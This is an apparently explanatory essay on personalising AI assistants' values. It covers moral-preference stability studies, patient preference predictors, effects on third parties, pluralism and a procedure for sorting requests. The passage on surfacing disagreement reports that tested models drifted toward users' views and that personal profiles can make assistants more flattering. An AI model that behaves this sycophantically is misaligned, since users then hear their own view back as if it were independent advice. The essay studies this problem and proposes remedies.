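Separate moral weights are worth using only if people's moral choices are reasonably stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

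In the larger of two studies, 52 participants made their own usual choice over 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On three divisive pairs they did so 86% to 88% of the time, with individuals ranging from 50% (chance) to 100%. Allowing for that spread, a typical participant would give the same answer on two occasions roughly 80% of the time. The figure was 68% in the study of replies that draw on an assistant's memory, so moral choices aren't necessarily less stable than other preferences.

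Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why participants changed their answers. They had to confirm each choice and went back on fewer than 2% of them. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. Answers changed most often when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the person's choices gave the two patients nearly equal priority, which suggests that people wavered when the choice was close.

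Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. The ranges in the table cover two kinds of model.

| Models compared | First study (19 people) | Second study (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81–85% | 80–83% |
| Different people | 75–80% | 73–78% |
| Simulated person who always follows one rule, different sessions | 88–90% | 89% |

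A model of the same person from another day was only five or six points closer than a model of a stranger. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the personal models, because the researchers fitted each of them to a single session but used all of a person's sessions when comparing different people. Some of the disagreement also comes from fitting a model to so few choices. The last row shows that even a perfectly consistent person's models differ on 10% to 12% of pairs. Still, people's judgements about kidneys evidently have a lot in common, which leaves fewer differences for similarity weighting to use.

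Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, and changed them more often when the pairs involved more trade-offs. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices and compared it with one language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices. The personal networks made fewer errors, whether or not participants were consistent. This result favours personal models of moral choice, but the two types of model also differed in design and in how they used the data, so personalisation may not explain the whole improvement.

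The personal networks were much less accurate for people whose choices shifted. Some participants had below-average stability in both their answers and the models fitted to them. For this group, one type of network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for participants who were stable in both respects. The unstable group's errors also tended to increase with the time since the training session.

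It is unclear how developers should handle such changes. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that one can't tell from people's choices alone which explanation is right, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

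According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), a person's first few choices can be unstable and may not reflect the preferences they settle on. This is a problem for systems that ask a new user only a handful of questions. The first answers are especially influential when the system chooses questions by expected information gain, because they determine what it asks next. Developers could start with a few practice questions that don't count, or repeat the first questions at the end.

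### Predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes

Medical ethicists have long debated whether an accurate prediction of what a patient would choose is a reason to act on it. Doctors sometimes have to treat a patient who can't express a wish and has left no instructions. Under the usual standard, substituted judgment, relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a normative claim (doctors should do what the patient would have decided). A better predictor helps answer the question but can't show that doctors should act on the answer.

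Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions*, argue that the standard approach often fails to give patients the treatment they would want and puts relatives under great stress. They propose a statistical predictor that would survey a large sample of the public about treatment in hypothetical situations, record details such as age and gender, and use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would want. The predictor wouldn't need to be very accurate to be useful. According to research reviewed in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), relatives identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

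Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman whose doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population survey might suggest that most young women with her background would not. Earp and colleagues would instead fine-tune a language model on her own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers, and that model might predict that she would want it to continue.

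The survey method resembles grouping users by demographic labels, and the fine-tuned language model is a personal model. Neighbour weighting falls between them. It uses a person's own choices to find similar people, but its prediction comes from what those people chose.

One objection to deciding by similarity comes from the law. Suppose 90 of the 100 people at a concert climbed the fence without paying. Anyone picked at random from the crowd probably didn't pay, yet it seems wrong to fine that person without any evidence about what they did. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, argues that predicting a patient's wishes from population data raises the same problem. If we think relying on statistics alone is a serious problem in court, we should also worry about it in medicine. The predictor is easier to defend in one respect, because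 a court can let the concertgoer go, but doctors have to either continue feeding the patient or stop, and ignoring the statistics doesn't make either choice more faithful to the patient's wishes.

The objection has some force against neighbour weighting too. If Dana's neighbours oppose euthanasia, that doesn't establish that she does, even though her own answers selected them. A personal model avoids this problem, but only if it has enough of her moral choices to learn from.

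Other critics object that an accurate prediction can still fail to respect a patient's autonomy. John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, finds it ethically troubling to rely on predictors in life-or-death cases. Earp and colleagues discuss a strong version of his view, in which a decision for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence the patient would have considered. They reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him last week that she wanted, doctors take his report into account even if he never understood her reasons.

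Whether predicting someone's preferences respects their autonomy depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, contrasts autonomy as sovereignty, which requires people to weigh the options and decide for themselves, with autonomy as authenticity, which requires only that decisions fit their preferences. A good predictor can serve authenticity, but like a relative's guess, it doesn't let the person decide for themselves.

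Patients may also care how others reach the decision. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* distinguishes objecting to a treatment from objecting that "a decision was made for reasons I do not endorse". Someone might accept a prediction based on their medical records but not one based on their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let people exclude sources in advance. One default is unlikely to suit everybody, since *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) found no goal for such decisions that a clear majority of patients put first.

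There are practical doubts as well. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, asks which facts about a patient should go into a predictor, how much each should count, and what to do when several reasonable models disagree. The earlier example with Ana, Ben and Chloe had this problem, because taking the square root of their weights changed the system's choice of reply. Such sensitivity is tolerable when the system is choosing between two cover letters, but not when its choice decides whether someone lives.

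Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, adds that people's stated preferences about future treatment are only 60% to 80% reliable, so nobody can validate a predictor beyond that limit. The best result cited in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), an accuracy of up to 70.6% from another team's early prototype, is already within this range. That team considers it as good as or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Researchers can test predictors only on people who can still answer, and the answers concern imagined situations.

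The strongest argument for these predictors is that somebody must decide and the patient can't. Neither is usually true of a person talking to an assistant. If the assistant needs to know whether Dana thinks euthanasia is wrong, it can ask her, which respects her sovereignty as well as her preferences. A prediction may also be the wrong response. Substituted judgment aims to reproduce the patient's own answer, but someone who asks whether to report a brother for fraud may want to hear a consideration they have missed, which even an accurate prediction of their current view wouldn't provide.

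### Other people's interests

When a user compares two replies, their choice shows which one they prefer, but not how either would affect other people. Suppose a landlord asks for an advertisement that will put off families with children. A perfect reward model for this landlord would give its highest score to the advertisement that best deters them. The families have not rated any replies, and the users most similar to the landlord may well be other landlords, so using their feedback too would further favour landlords over families.

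LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that asking whether a system is aligned makes little sense without also asking for whom, and what is sacrificed. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities that the software affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix concludes that conflicts between the people a system serves and the people it affects are a matter for institutions as well as engineers. Higher held-out accuracy can't resolve these conflicts, because it is measured only on the people who gave feedback.

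Decisions that bind a group need a procedure that its members can accept. Suppose ten households share a courtyard and want a rule about noise, and each asks its own assistant what would be fair. A trumpet player's assistant might propose quiet after eleven at night, while a night-shift nurse's assistant might propose quiet until four in the afternoon. Both may be right about what their users consider fair, but each household then comes to the meeting with a persuasive case for its own side.

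Averaging the ten reward models would not make the rule fair either. As explained earlier, people who choose consistently get larger reward differences, so they would have more influence than people who waver, and nobody agreed to that. The households would do better to hear each other's reasons and vote. An assistant could help by explaining what burdens each proposal would place on the others, as long as it gave every household the same account. Similarly, a hospital could use models of people's moral choices as evidence when it writes a kidney allocation policy, but it shouldn't let each doctor's personal model pick the patient.

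### Conflicts that one score cannot express

Even when a decision affects only the user, a single score may misrepresent what they value. Suppose someone is torn between a blunt, honest reply and a kind one that leaves something out. If they choose each about half the time, a reward model gives the two replies equal scores. Suppose the developers then improve the honest reply slightly, raising its score by 0.2. A user who considered the replies equally good should now prefer the honest one, but a user torn between honesty and kindness may remain just as torn. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same prediction for both users, raising the chance that they choose the honest reply from 50% to 55%.

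Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, traces this problem to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no set of weights is correct, so more feedback will not reveal one. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

Engineers can keep a separate score for each value and discard a reply only if another reply scores higher on every value. Suppose four replies have honesty and kindness scores of (9, 3), (6, 6), (3, 9) and (5, 5). Engineers would discard (5, 5) because (6, 6) is higher on both values, and keep the other three. But the assistant still has to send one reply, and choosing among the three requires weighting the values again. Spizzirri notes that the system could ask a person each time, but objects that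 this doesn't scale.

That objection is convincing for a system that moderates millions of posts, but weaker for an assistant, because the person affected by the choice is already in the conversation and the assistant can easily show them two of the three replies. Weights can also predict choices well without correctly describing someone's values, as the kidney models show. A user whose weights favour kindness does not necessarily accept every sacrifice of honesty that those weights imply.

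### The case for personalising values

Personalising style and leaving values alone is too simple a rule, because an answer given to everyone still reflects somebody's values. Ali and colleagues warn that small groups of developers often define the norms for these systems, which can exclude people with other outlooks. The 21 language models in the Community Alignment study leaned towards secular values and self-expression, so many users already receive advice that fits someone else's outlook better than their own.

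Some requests also call for an answer that respects the user's outlook. Someone who asks how to arrange a Muslim funeral doesn't want a discussion of whether funerals need religion. Refusing to reason within the user's beliefs would be unhelpful and condescending.

This argument is much stronger for values that users state than for values that a system infers. A recent convert to Islam may still write like their secular friends and choose the same kinds of replies, so similarity weighting would assign them the outlook they have just given up. Users can also qualify or take back a belief they have stated, whereas an inferred belief may affect replies for months without their noticing.

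There is broad support for some outer limit on personalisation. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed tiers in which national or international rules come first, the provider's rules apply within those, and users can adapt the assistant only within both. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues more specifically that an assistant should solve the user's problem as competently as it can, subject to factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If it meets these requirements, it may adapt its language, its conventions and how it handles legitimate trade-offs between values.

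Kazeev and Phan treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints instead of giving them weights. If a false but flattering reply has a personal reward of 3.0 and a true one has 1.0, adding 1.5 to the true reply for its accuracy raises it only to 2.5, so it still loses. Under a constraint, the false reply is excluded whatever its reward. The same rule excludes well-meant lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that the patient keeps taking it. The assistant may still write persuasively, for example by drafting a user's sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial.

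An obvious objection is that the floor is itself a set of contested values. Lawfulness is the most doubtful part, because some laws are unjust and some require false statements. Kazeev and Phan accept that an assistant may have to omit what a law forbids it to mention, but they hold that it violates the floor if it asserts something it represents as false. Accuracy is easier to defend, since a user's outlook does not affect whether a vaccine works.

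Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) go further and reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences. According to Kazeev and Phan, they propose that the people with a stake in a system negotiate the standards it follows. Kazeev and Phan object that these people might agree on something that violates the floor. The two proposals seem to suit different problems. Negotiation works well for setting a courtyard noise rule, because the residents' agreement makes the rule fair, but it can't establish whether a vaccine works.

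### Showing several views, following one or matching a population

Within those limits, an assistant can treat disagreement in any of the three ways that Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

| Aim | What the assistant does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | presents the main positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access | does it cover the views that people actually hold and can defend? |
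| Steerable pluralism | answers from a specified standpoint, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first | does it follow that standpoint faithfully? |
| Distributional pluralism | gives each answer as often as the population does, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | do the shares match? |

A personalised reward model is closest to the steerable kind, but Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate aim, because a system that predicts one user's preferences may not represent disagreement among many users. An assistant could satisfy each resident of the city without telling any of them that the others disagree.

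Overton pluralism is usually the best default when a person asks about a contested value, and steerable pluralism suits someone who has named a standpoint. Matching a population is more useful for simulating a survey than for giving advice. With that approach, a user who asks once about car-free streets would get the least popular answer 20% of the time, with no sign that it was.

Each aim also requires evidence about what people think, and dividing survey data among many groups leaves few people in each. If developers survey 1,000 people and divide them by six age bands, two genders and five religions, the 60 groups will average about 17 people each. An estimate that half of a group that size supports car-free streets would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so small groups may appear to disagree only because of sampling error. Overton pluralism requires less evidence because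 it depends on which views have serious support, not on how many people hold each one, though someone must still decide which views qualify.

### Surfacing disagreement

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralism has to be visible within a single conversation. If an assistant agrees with whoever is talking to it, its replies will vary across users as much as opinions do, so testing it across the whole population would reveal no problem, even though each user hears only their own view. Personalised rewards could make this worse, given the earlier evidence that profiles often make assistants more flattering.

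Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend three habits, which they call scoping, signalling and repair. Suppose a user says that assisted dying should be legal for anyone who wants it. Scoping means making clear that the assistant is reasoning from individual choice, which not everyone puts first. Signalling means mentioning the conflict with other reasonable views, such as the fear that ill people will feel pressure to die. Repair applies if the user objects. The assistant should change its position if the user offers a new argument, such as a safeguard it hadn't considered, and say that this is why, but not because the user repeats the claim more angrily.

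Ordinary comparisons may teach a model the opposite, for the same reason they can teach it sycophancy. Repair depends on why the assistant changed its mind between turns, so comparisons of single replies are a poor way to teach repair.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on prompts about contested values. Both shifted towards the user's view and scored poorly on repair. The test was small (198 cases for one model and 100 for the other), and newer models have since replaced both. Scoring also requires someone to judge which changes of position are principled, and the researchers acknowledge that people with different values may judge this differently.

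Telling users that others disagree is not always welcome or useful. A grieving user who says their mother is in heaven doesn't need to hear that others doubt it. An assistant has the strongest reason to mention disagreement when the user is deciding something or has asked what is right.

### Sorting requests before applying personal weights

Developers can combine these ideas by checking what kind of request they have before they use any personal weights:

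1. Could the reply seriously harm someone other than the user? If so, common rules decide whether and how far to help.
2. Does the request depend on a question of fact? If so, every user gets the same facts.
3. Does it depend on a value about which reasonable people disagree? If so, the assistant follows a standpoint that the user has stated, or sets out the main views if they haven't stated one.
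4. Whatever remains is a matter of taste, and the personal weights decide.

The order matters because a user's taste can be relevant to the wording of any reply, but a rule that protects other people should hold regardless of taste. The table shows the result for four prompts.

| Prompt | Kind of request | What personal weights may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Write a toast for my sister's wedding | taste | the choice of reply |
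| Do I have a duty to live near my ageing parents? | contested value | length, tone and examples |
| Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | fact | wording and amount of detail |
| How can I read my partner's messages without her knowing? | harm to others | the tone of the refusal |

The earlier methods were all designed for requests like the wedding toast. If the user and their neighbours like short, funny speeches, the assistant should write one, and a mistake does little harm because the user can ask for another.

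For the question about parents, suppose the assistant has four candidate replies. A firm yes has a personal reward of 2.4, because similar users value family duty, and a firm no has 0.3. The other two replies explain both views and ask about the user's situation; the short version has a reward of 1.5 and the long one 1.1. Personal weights alone would select the firm yes. With sorting, only the last two replies are eligible, and the short one is selected because the user prefers brevity. If the user had asked what Confucian ethics says, the assistant could answer from that standpoint.

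The answer to the vaccine question is no for everyone. An anxious parent may want a gentle explanation and a nurse may want the studies. Personal weights can help with that, but they must not affect the answer, even if most of the user's neighbours believe that the vaccine is dangerous. In the last example, the reply affects the partner, who has no say in it, so neither the user's past choices nor those of similar users should count as reasons to help. The assistant can still offer to talk about the suspicion behind the request.

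This procedure works only if developers can separate style from values in the reward model, and learned components may mix the two. Developers can check by writing pairs of replies that take opposite moral positions but match in style and length. If a component meant to measure warmth consistently scores one position higher, its weight will let the user's inferred values influence the choice of reply again, so developers should leave it out for contested questions.

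The assistant will also sometimes sort questions wrongly. If it treats a matter of taste, such as the style of a wedding toast, as a contested value, the user gets a tedious survey of opinions. The opposite mistake is harder for the user to notice, because they get their own presumed opinion back and may take it for independent advice. Doubtful cases should therefore count as contested. Deciding what counts as contested is itself a judgement about values, so developers should publish the categories and give people outside the company a way to challenge them.

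Many requests belong to more than one category. Suppose someone who wants residents to have a veto over phone masts asks for a funny leaflet telling the neighbours that a new mast will give them cancer. How funny the leaflet should be is a matter of taste. Whether residents should have a veto is a contested question of values, and the user is entitled to help arguing for one. The cancer claim is a question of fact. The evidence doesn't support it, and it could frighten people who never asked for the leaflet. The assistant can therefore write a funny leaflet demanding a veto, leave out the cancer claim, and tell the user why.
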